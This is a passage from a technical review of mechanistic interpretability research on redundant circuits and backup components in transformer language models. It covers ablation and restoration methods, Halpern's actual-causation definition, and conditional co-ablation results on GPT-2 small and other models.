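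Despite this variation, the circuits shared a stable core. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions performed nearly as well as a full circuit. The 20 circuits found in GPT-2 small with the overlap penalty seem to share much less, with only 11 edges in common out of a combined 7,382. But that figure counts only edges that appear in all 20 circuits, which is a harsh standard. If a search finds each important edge 90% of the time, only 12% of those edges will appear in all 20 runs. In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all five conditions kept just 14% of the circuits' accuracy, while those found in most conditions kept nearly all of it.

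This study goes further than the others discussed here in separating the reasons for finding several circuits. Repeated runs measure how much the search and the choice of prompts contribute. Moving to the next higher or lower pruning threshold changed circuit size by a factor of two to three but hardly changed how well band-specific edges worked on other bands, so the result does not depend on one lenient setting. As a control, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The resulting circuits differed in function as well as structure, which shows that the method can detect real differences.

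They also found another way that tests can be too lenient. Many researchers keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges the search rejected. For the edges common to all conditions in the largest model, this raised accuracy by 85 percentage points, so an incomplete circuit can look almost perfect.

The design does not show whether the interchangeable edges belong to duplicate routes. Removing one circuit left no correct answers in 69 of the 75 cases and almost none in the other six, so the rest of the network did not contain a complete spare circuit. The interchangeable edges may be more like the fifty small contributors in the earlier example. If a circuit needs any 25 of the fifty, there are more than $10^{14}$ ways to choose them, and two random choices typically share about a third of their combined members. No choice is a backup for another, because they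 all draw on the same fifty.

### The choice of method and unit

The choice of search method can matter more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks, from addition to science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of components with the largest estimated effects. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept in at least half of the examples. They estimated the effects with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both approximate the effect of replacing a component's output without testing each component separately.

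The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by 23% on average. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped more, by 56% on average. EAP-IG and RelP scores for the same example were only weakly correlated, so duplicate routes are not needed to explain the disagreement between the methods.

The number of circuits also depends on the unit of analysis. When the units were attention heads and whole MLP layers, all six tasks seemed to share much of a single circuit. The task circuit typically covered 89% of an example's circuit under EAP-IG, and ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit did. When the units were individual MLP neurons, almost every example seemed to have its own circuit. The task circuit covered only about 4% of an example's circuit, although ablating a task's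 own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by 29 points more than ablating another task's did.

Prompts that need different facts may well use different neurons, so the small share of neurons that recur across prompts isn't necessarily a sign of redundancy. To show redundancy, researchers would have to find separate groups of neurons that each support the same answer to the same prompt. Li and Subramani tested circuits by removing them rather than running them alone, so their results do not show how many such groups exist.

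### Every subset of twelve neurons

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examined groups of neurons small enough to test every subset, one prompt at a time. The prompts were two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer "Scar", a model first has to work out that the main character is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons that strongly reduced the final answer's lead over the intermediate one (Scar's over Simba's) when their activations were replaced with those from a simpler question (who the main character is).

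Each neuron can either keep its own activation or receive the one from the simpler question, so there are $2^{12}$ = 4,096 combinations. Yavuz measured all of them, so the results within this group don't depend on arbitrary search choices, although choosing the 12 neurons did involve a search. A subset flipped the answer if replacing its activations made "Simba" score higher than "Scar".

| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flipped an answer | Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets |
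|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons from the same layers never flipped an answer. In the last column, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. Yavuz identified these pairs from the scores but did not check them by having the model generate its answer.

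Disjoint subsets were much more common when the model was unsure. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and calls the finding exploratory, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so suppose that each of the 12 lowers the lead by 0.5 logits, which makes them equally interchangeable whatever the lead is. If the lead is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If the lead is 4, it takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must share some.

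These disjoint subsets are also close to the opposite of redundancy in the engineering sense. In the example of three copies and a vote, a wrong value in any one copy doesn't change the result, whereas here, replacing the values in either of two small groups with those from another question is enough to change the answer. An explanation that names one of the groups is therefore not unique, and the model is vulnerable in more than one place.

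A group of neurons can pass the usual comparison with random neurons without carrying information about the question. In a separate experiment on the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, Yavuz selected 12 neurons that mattered for two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for reworded and new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions barely changed the lead, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. Zero ablation had therefore removed a roughly constant signal that the model relied on, and there was no sign that it had removed anything specific to the question.

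These were different neurons in a different model, so the result does not undermine the counts in the table. On the two-step questions, activations from unrelated questions did disrupt the answer, typically reducing the lead by 85% to 92%. Those neurons therefore do respond to the question, although part of their effect on the answer is general disruption unrelated to Simba.

### Compact circuits in a sparse transformer

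Superposition makes all of these results harder to interpret, because a neuron or head that serves several functions can belong to many circuits. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) reduced this problem by training a five-layer model on children's stories with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer active at a time. Its neurons were much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary transformer with the same loss.

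For each of 16 prompts, researchers searched for a small circuit that could reproduce at least 95% of the model's probability for the next word. They succeeded on 15, with a median circuit size of 12 neurons. When they fixed the size at 20 neurons, removing the circuit left a median of 12% of the original probability.

On some prompts, however, much of the model's prediction remained after the circuit was deleted. After "She brushed her hair and looked in the", the model gave "mirror" a probability of 99.9%. Three neurons were enough to reproduce 96% of this probability, but deleting them left 90% of it, and deleting a circuit of 20 neurons still left 62%. Korznikov and colleagues take such cases as a sign of redundant pathways.

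Probabilities overstate how much of the support for "mirror" survived the deletions. Log-odds, defined as log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, follow the logits more closely. Deleting the three neurons lowered the log-odds of "mirror" from about 7 to about 2, and deleting the 20 lowered them to 0.5. The circuit therefore supplied most of the support for the word, but the rest of the network supplied enough to keep it more likely than not. The deletions alone do not show whether the other neurons were backups or had been contributing all along.

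### Several circuits without dropout

None of these studies compares models that differ only in training noise, so none can show that noise increases the number of circuits. But dropout is not necessary for finding several circuits, since Makou and colleagues found interchangeable ones in all five Pythia sizes they tested, and the Pythia models were trained without dropout.

Chen and colleagues also searched Pythia-160M 20 times for circuits that perform the name task, without the overlap penalty. The circuits shared 50 of their combined 11,112 edges (0.45%). The circuits from GPT-2 small, which was trained with dropout, shared 20 of 6,560 (0.30%). This small difference is not reliable evidence about the effect of dropout, because the Pythia circuits were more than twice as large and only about 80% accurate, compared with almost 100% for GPT-2 small.

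Models can also differ greatly when none of them used dropout. In the experiments by Makou and colleagues, the average share of edges found in all five conditions fell from 74% in the smallest Pythia model to 27% in the largest.

Comparing training with and without dropout would take little compute on the sparse transformer. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions with the same random seed and data order, varying only the width of the MLP layers and the number of active neurons. Someone could retrain a few of these with dropout, using several seeds, and measure how much of each prediction remains after removing a compact circuit. If dropout creates duplicate routes, models trained with it should retain more of the prediction, measured in log-odds and compared at equal loss.

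## Drawing causal conclusions when components are redundant

Researchers who find several circuits for one behaviour still have to decide which components cause the behaviour. When components are redundant, that question can have more than one reasonable answer, even in a network small enough to understand completely.

### Two sufficient causes

Suppose an output is on whenever at least one of two components, P and Q, is on, and both are on for the prompt under study. A researcher can start from the intact run and switch components off, which is ablation. The alternative is restoration, which starts from a disrupted run with both components off and puts back values from the intact run. The table compares this case with two other simple arrangements:

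| Intervention | Either is enough | Both are needed | Contributions add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate P | No change | Turns off | Loses half |
| Ablate P and Q | Turns off | Turns off | Loses everything |
| Restore P | Turns on | No change | Gains half |

Suppose either of two components, P and Q, is enough to produce the output. Ablating one at a time suggests that neither matters, restoring just one suggests that it can produce the output alone, and ablating both suggests that the output depends on the pair. Ablating Q and restoring P leave the network in the same state, with P on and Q off. They lead to different conclusions because ablation compares that state with the intact run, while restoration compares it with the disrupted run, in which both are off.

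Chen and colleagues, in their work on logic gates, derive the general rule that a search based on ablation finds every input to an AND gate but can miss inputs to an OR gate, while a search based on restoration does the reverse. Both find additive inputs, whose contributions sum. Running both searches therefore sorts the connections by type, as long as the two searches use comparable cut-offs. If one search is stricter, it misses some additive inputs, which then look like inputs to a gate.

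The connections found also depend on the type of ablation search. A gradient method scores each connection in the intact network, where neither input of an OR gate has any effect on its own, so it misses both. A search that removes connections one at a time drops P, which makes Q essential, so it keeps Q.

The two standard tests of a circuit require it to include different gate inputs. To be faithful, a circuit needs all the inputs of each AND gate but only one input of each OR gate. To pass the removal test for completeness, it needs all the inputs of each OR gate but only one input of each AND gate, because removing one input disables an AND gate. A circuit can therefore pass the removal test without being able to perform the task.

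Restoration reveals both P and Q only because both were active in the intact run. If Q is instead a dormant backup, restoring it to its intact value has no effect because that value is off. The researcher will then discover Q only by ablating P first and then Q as well, as with B in the four-component network.

### Being needed and doing the work

Philosophers have long discussed both arrangements. They usually start with the but-for test, by which X caused Y if Y would not have happened without X. In a case of overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and neither throw passes the test because the other would have broken the bottle anyway. In a case of pre-emption, Suzy's rock arrives just before Billy's, and her throw still fails the test although it clearly broke the bottle.

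Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that interpretability researchers face the same problem because their methods rely on counterfactual tests of this kind. Mueller classifies backup heads as pre-emption and expects ordinary ablation to reveal the primary component but not its backup. That is true only if the backup is imperfect, because a perfect backup hides the primary component too.

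Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, deals with both cases by allowing some facts to stay fixed during the test. Let $X$ be one or more variables whose actual values are $x$. Then $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. $X = x$ and the outcome both occurred.
2. For some other value $x'$ and some set $W$ of other variables, changing $X$ to $x'$ while holding $W$ at its actual values prevents the outcome.
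3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

If $W$ is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. Suzy's throw counts as a cause because, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle survives without her throw. No choice of $W$ gives this result for Billy's throw.

In Halpern's example of overdetermination, either a dropped match or a lightning strike would have been enough to start a forest fire. Removing just one does not prevent the fire, but removing both does, so the two together are the cause and each is part of a cause. If the fire had needed both, each would be a cause by itself.

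The four-component network from the start shows how this separates being necessary for an outcome from causing it. The outcome here is a score above 1.5. Deleting D lowers the score from 2.5 to 1.5, so D is necessary for the outcome. Deleting A leaves a score of 2, because B switches on, so A is not necessary. But if B is held at its actual value of 0, deleting A lowers the score to 1. A is therefore an actual cause, and B, which contributed nothing, is not. Measuring a direct effect is similar, since it holds every other component at its output in the intact network.

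Whether a component counts as a cause can depend on how finely one describes the system. Halpern adds variables to the forest fire example that record whether the fire started from lightning alone, from the match alone, or from both. If one holds the two "alone" variables at their actual value of "no", removing either the lightning or the match prevents the fire, so each is now a full cause. If one adds only the variable for the match alone, lightning becomes the sole cause and the match is not part of any cause. Describing a network by its neurons instead of its layers also changes what one can hold fixed, so it could change whether two redundant heads count as causes or as parts of a cause.

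Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition of actual causation is the right one. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) discusses an example where Halpern agrees that his modified definition gives the wrong answer. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) defines both terms relative to the theory of causation one adopts. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) nevertheless applies Halpern's definition to neural networks. To avoid this dispute, researchers can report the effect of an ablation twice, once with the other components free to respond and once with them held fixed.

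Mueller also points out that one event can cause a second, and the second a third, without the first causing the third. For example, a boulder rolling towards a hiker makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker, but the boulder does not cause the hiker to survive. Similarly, deleting the name movers makes the backups contribute more, and that contribution raises the right name's score, but deleting the name movers does not raise the score. So a researcher who has confirmed every connection in a circuit separately still has to test whether the start of a chain affects its end.

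### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues developed conditional co-ablation, a method for finding backups. The researcher supplies a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers, and the method ranks every other head by how much more its removal matters once $S$ has been removed.

Let $z_M$ be the model's logits after ablating the set of heads $M$, and $z_0$ the intact logits. For a candidate head $u$, the two effects to compare are

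$$\delta_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$$

These are lists with one number for each possible next token. Gong and colleagues reduce each list $v$ to a single magnitude,

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \text{average over prompts of } \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$ and $\bar v$ is the average of $v$ weighted by those probabilities. A change that shifts all logits equally counts as zero, because it does not affect the predictions. The score of head $u$ is

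$$\mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

With only two possible answers, $\mathcal{E}$ is proportional to the squared change in the right answer's lead. The scores below ignore the constant factor. In the four-component network, with A as the primary set, deleting B changes the lead by 0 before A is removed and by 1 afterwards, so B scores 1. D's effect is the same in both states, so D scores 0. C's effect falls from 0.5 to 0, so C scores −0.25. The method therefore ranks the backup above the counterweight.

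But squaring hides the direction of an effect. A head that becomes harmful after the removal would rank as a backup. A head that went from opposing the answer by 0.5 to supporting it by 0.3 would get a negative score, even though it had become useful.

Gong and colleagues' proof that measurements on the intact model can miss a dormant backup uses a model that writes an output with strength

$$q + (1 - q)\,b$$

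where $q$ is 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it is not, and $b$ is the backup's activation. A second, irrelevant unit has the same activation as the backup, 1, but nothing reads it. While the primary set is present, the strength is 1 whatever $b$ is. Ablating the backup has no effect, and the gradient with respect to $b$, which is $1 - q$, is zero. The irrelevant unit gives exactly the same measurements. Once the primary set is gone, the strength equals $b$, so ablating the backup removes the output while ablating the irrelevant unit still does nothing.

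This construction is an OR gate with both inputs active. Restoring the backup to a disrupted run would also reveal it, so conditional ablation is not the only method that works here. Conditional ablation is more valuable when the backup stays inactive until the primary component fails, because restoration misses that kind of backup too.

The interaction of a group of components is the part of their joint effect that ablating smaller groups does not account for. By a second theorem, the change in a candidate's effect, $\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u$, equals the sum of all its interactions with members of $S$, singly or in groups. With three name movers, there are seven such interactions: three with single name movers, three with pairs and one with all three. Comparing two states gives their sum without measuring each one, but it can't show whether large interactions have cancelled.

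### How well it finds the known backups

Gong and colleagues removed GPT-2 small's three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads. They scored the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would score 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single ablation and 0.665 for the best method that attributes the intact model's output to its heads.

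Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal gave 0.758, because heads that always matter also rank highly. Ranking them by the difference in effect between the two states, measured with a gradient method, gave 0.938. Most of the improvement therefore comes from comparing the states rather than from how the effect is measured.

The figure of 0.665 understates how well backups can be identified from the intact model. Ranking heads by how closely their output strength tracks the name movers' across prompts gave 0.93, and ranking them by their attention to the right name gave 0.96. These results do not contradict the theorem, because it concerns perfectly dormant backups, and the real ones already attend to the right name in the intact model. However, the attention ranking requires knowing what a name mover does, while conditional co-ablation requires knowing only which heads to remove.

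A ranking with an AUC of 0.941 can also have many mistakes near the top, since only 8 of the 141 heads are documented backups. Four of the eight highest-ranked heads were documented backups.

Wang and colleagues had identified these backups by removing the same name movers, so using them as a reference set could be circular. Gong and colleagues therefore built another reference set from the intact model alone, choosing heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little. Three of the five heads in this set were documented backups. Conditional co-ablation recovered the set with an AUC of 0.983.

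The ranking depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of 0.40, so a disturbance of similar size is not enough to expose the backups. Removing only one of the three name movers still gave an AUC of 0.94, but removing four unrelated heads along with all three lowered it to 0.74.

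One test of whether the method could complete a circuit compared how much the full model and the circuit each lost when the name movers were removed. For a circuit without backups, the two losses differed by 0.47 logits. Adding the eight highest-ranked heads reduced the difference to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50. The documented circuit, with all its known backups, had a difference of 0.30. The smallest difference, 0.18, came from ranking heads only by their effect after the removal, although that ranking is much worse at identifying backups. A circuit can therefore match the full model more closely on this test without containing the right heads. The test also covers only one removal, whereas completeness requires the circuit and the model to agree whichever subset is removed.

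Another test compared deleting the name movers and the eight selected heads with deleting the name movers and the documented backups. The right name's lead differed between the two by 0.99 logits on average, compared with 1.24 when random heads replaced the selected ones. By this measure, the selection is only moderately better than chance, although Gong and colleagues describe it as a close match.

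The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. In GPT-2 small, the ranking agreed with how much repair each head performed in eleven of twelve tests covering four types of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, deleting the selected heads along with the main induction heads did more damage than deleting random ones. The ratio averaged 6.7, but the best intact-model method did slightly better, at 6.9.

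### Why the reported losses differ

When Gong and colleagues deleted the three name movers, the correct name's lead fell by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. Wang and colleagues had reported a 5% fall, or about 0.2 from a lead of 3.56.

Neither paper explains the discrepancy, but at least two differences in method could. Gong and colleagues used zero ablation, while Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which keeps the constant part of a head's output that later heads may rely on. Gong and colleagues also used one prompt template, while Wang and colleagues used 15, and this probably accounts for much of the difference in the intact lead.

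Some of the discrepancy may also be ordinary variation. In another experiment by Gong and colleagues, deleting the name movers lowered the lead by 0.23. Running both kinds of ablation on both sets of prompts would show how much each factor contributes. Both losses are still small compared with the name movers' direct contribution, which Gong and colleagues measured at 2.52 logits.

### Backups and counterweights together

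*Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes self-repair to weakening opposition, while Gong and colleagues describe backups that take over. Their measurements mostly agree, and both mechanisms appear in the same experiment on GPT-2 small.

Deleting the name movers removed 2.52 logits of direct contribution but lowered the right name's lead by only 0.28, so other components made up 2.24. The eight documented backups increased their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. The remaining 133 heads went from −0.77 to 0.39, a gain of 1.17. As a group, those heads had opposed the right name in the intact model, as counterweights do, and about two-thirds of their gain came from the disappearance of that net opposition. Each account therefore explains a large part of the repair. (These are net totals, and they include any amplification by the final normalisation.)

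As a group, the documented backups already supported the right name in the intact model, so "opposition" is the wrong description. Calling them "dormant" is an exaggeration, because their contribution was more than a fifth of the name movers'.

Gong and colleagues confirmed that the backups matter by preventing them from responding. After removing the name movers, they held the backups at the outputs they produce in the intact model, and the lead fell by a further 0.57 logits. That is only about half of the 1.11 logits the backups had gained, perhaps because other components compensated again.

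The response is also gradual in both papers. Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in four equal steps and measured how much deleting a backup then lowered the lead. The average reduction grew almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

In the dose experiment on GPT-2 small, four of the eight documented backups had a negative slope. Two others could not respond because they were in the same layer as the name movers that the experiment varied. The remaining two hardly responded. Gong and colleagues use one of these, head 6 in layer 10, as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21. The dose experiment varied only two of the three name movers, so the third may have made this head's contribution unnecessary. The two papers also measure a head's contribution differently.

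The papers disagree about whether weakening opposition explains all self-repair. The slopes are not enough to decide this, because a backup can also have a negative slope. But the backups contribute positively in the intact model and contribute more after the deletion, which is evidence against explaining every case by weakening opposition.

### Which claims redundancy undermines

Redundancy weakens claims of sufficiency less than other causal claims. If P can switch on the output, it can do so whether or not Q exists. But a circuit that can produce a behaviour in isolation may not be the one the model normally uses, as seemed to be the case with the three-edge circuit in GPT-2 small.

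The more damage ablating a component does, the safer it is to claim that the model needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that ablating an important component usually still has a noticeable effect, because self-repair is only partial. Mueller similarly grants that the effects of several causes in a network often add up, so each has a measurable effect. In 2024, Mueller also noted that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

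The circuit for the name task partly supports this reply. Deleting the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name reduced the lead by 1.31 logits, about half, so self-repair does not hide these heads. Deleting the name movers one at a time reduced it by an average of only 0.10 logits, or 4%. A search that kept only components with an effect of at least 5% would probably discard most or all of the name movers, despite their combined direct contribution of 2.52 logits. Wang and colleagues found them by measuring direct effects.

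Mueller also argues that models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case single ablations would systematically miss those kinds. Cut-offs make the problem worse by setting small effects to zero.

Claims that a circuit is complete are more fragile, because one untested combination of deletions can reveal a missing backup. When Wang and colleagues deleted random subsets of their circuit, or one whole group of heads at a time, the circuit and the full model responded similarly. They found large gaps only with a greedy search, which added heads to the deleted set one by one to make the responses differ as much as possible. The search found similarly large gaps in a simpler circuit without the backup or negative heads, so including those heads did not fix the worst cases.

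A single alternative circuit refutes a claim of uniqueness. Redundancy guarantees that there is one, although lenient tests can also produce alternatives without it.

The riskiest claim is that removing a component will remove a behaviour, because this is true only if no other route can produce the behaviour, including routes nobody has looked for. After Gong and colleagues deleted the three name movers and all eight documented backups, the right name's lead was still about half its original size, and the model preferred the right name on 71% of prompts. They warn that a behaviour could appear to be gone in an audit while the model computes it another way.

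### Practical remedies

Joint ablation is the most direct remedy, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Conditional co-ablation avoids this growth by fixing the primary set. Ranking 141 candidates takes 283 passes through the prompts and doesn't require gradients. Gong and colleagues ran the ranking with 48 prompts on a single graphics processor, which took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

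The researcher still has to choose the primary set. Direct effects or restoration can suggest one, but removing too small a set may reveal nothing. If five copies feed a majority vote, the researcher has to remove two before removing a third has any effect. Mueller suggests greedy searches over sets as a compromise between single ablations and testing every combination, but a greedy search also has nothing to guide it until some removal has an effect.

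The model's weights can help narrow the search. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* measured how closely the direction a core neuron writes to matches the directions later components read from. Across four models, this match predicted how strongly a component responded, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and it can be computed without running the model. It does not predict whether the component will help or oppose the answer, and it correlates about as well with the component's effect in the intact model. It is therefore better for choosing candidates than for confirming them.

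Resample ablation doesn't eliminate compensation, and even mean ablation is not neutral on every prompt. In GPT-2 small, the average output of one name mover head fell outside the range between its values on two matched prompts for 40% of the pairs, compared with 8% for another name mover head. Researchers can at least check whether a conclusion holds with different replacements. The AUC of conditional co-ablation stayed between 0.94 and 0.97 with zero, mean, resample and random replacements, while the AUC of single ablation varied from 0.60 to 0.75.

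Freezing normalisation removes one source of apparent repair with little extra work. The researcher records the scale at each normalisation step in the intact run and reuses it after the ablation. When Gong and colleagues did this, the AUC rose to 0.983 and the documented backups kept 81% of the growth in their effect, so rescaling had not created the signal. However, the frozen model no longer normalises its own activations, and its other components can still compensate.

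Testing a graded intervention at five doses takes about five times as many runs as a single ablation, and the method in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* also requires matched pairs of prompts with opposite answers. Beyond the range between the two prompts' values, most of the GPT-2 heads tested stopped responding in proportion to the dose, so a researcher can't extrapolate from small doses to a severe ablation.

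More varied prompts can distinguish components that are redundant only on a narrow task. Mueller imagines two neurons that help to predict the names of countries, one that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms. Either neuron might be enough on questions that contain both kinds of term, but their effects would differ on other text.

Testing every subset would show whether a circuit is complete on a given set of prompts, but even the 26 heads of the name circuit have about 67 million subsets. A greedy search tests far fewer, but failing to find a gap doesn't prove that there isn't one. To support a claim that an ablation has removed a behaviour, researchers should test the damaged model on new kinds of prompts and, if any of the behaviour remains, search that model again for the components now producing it.
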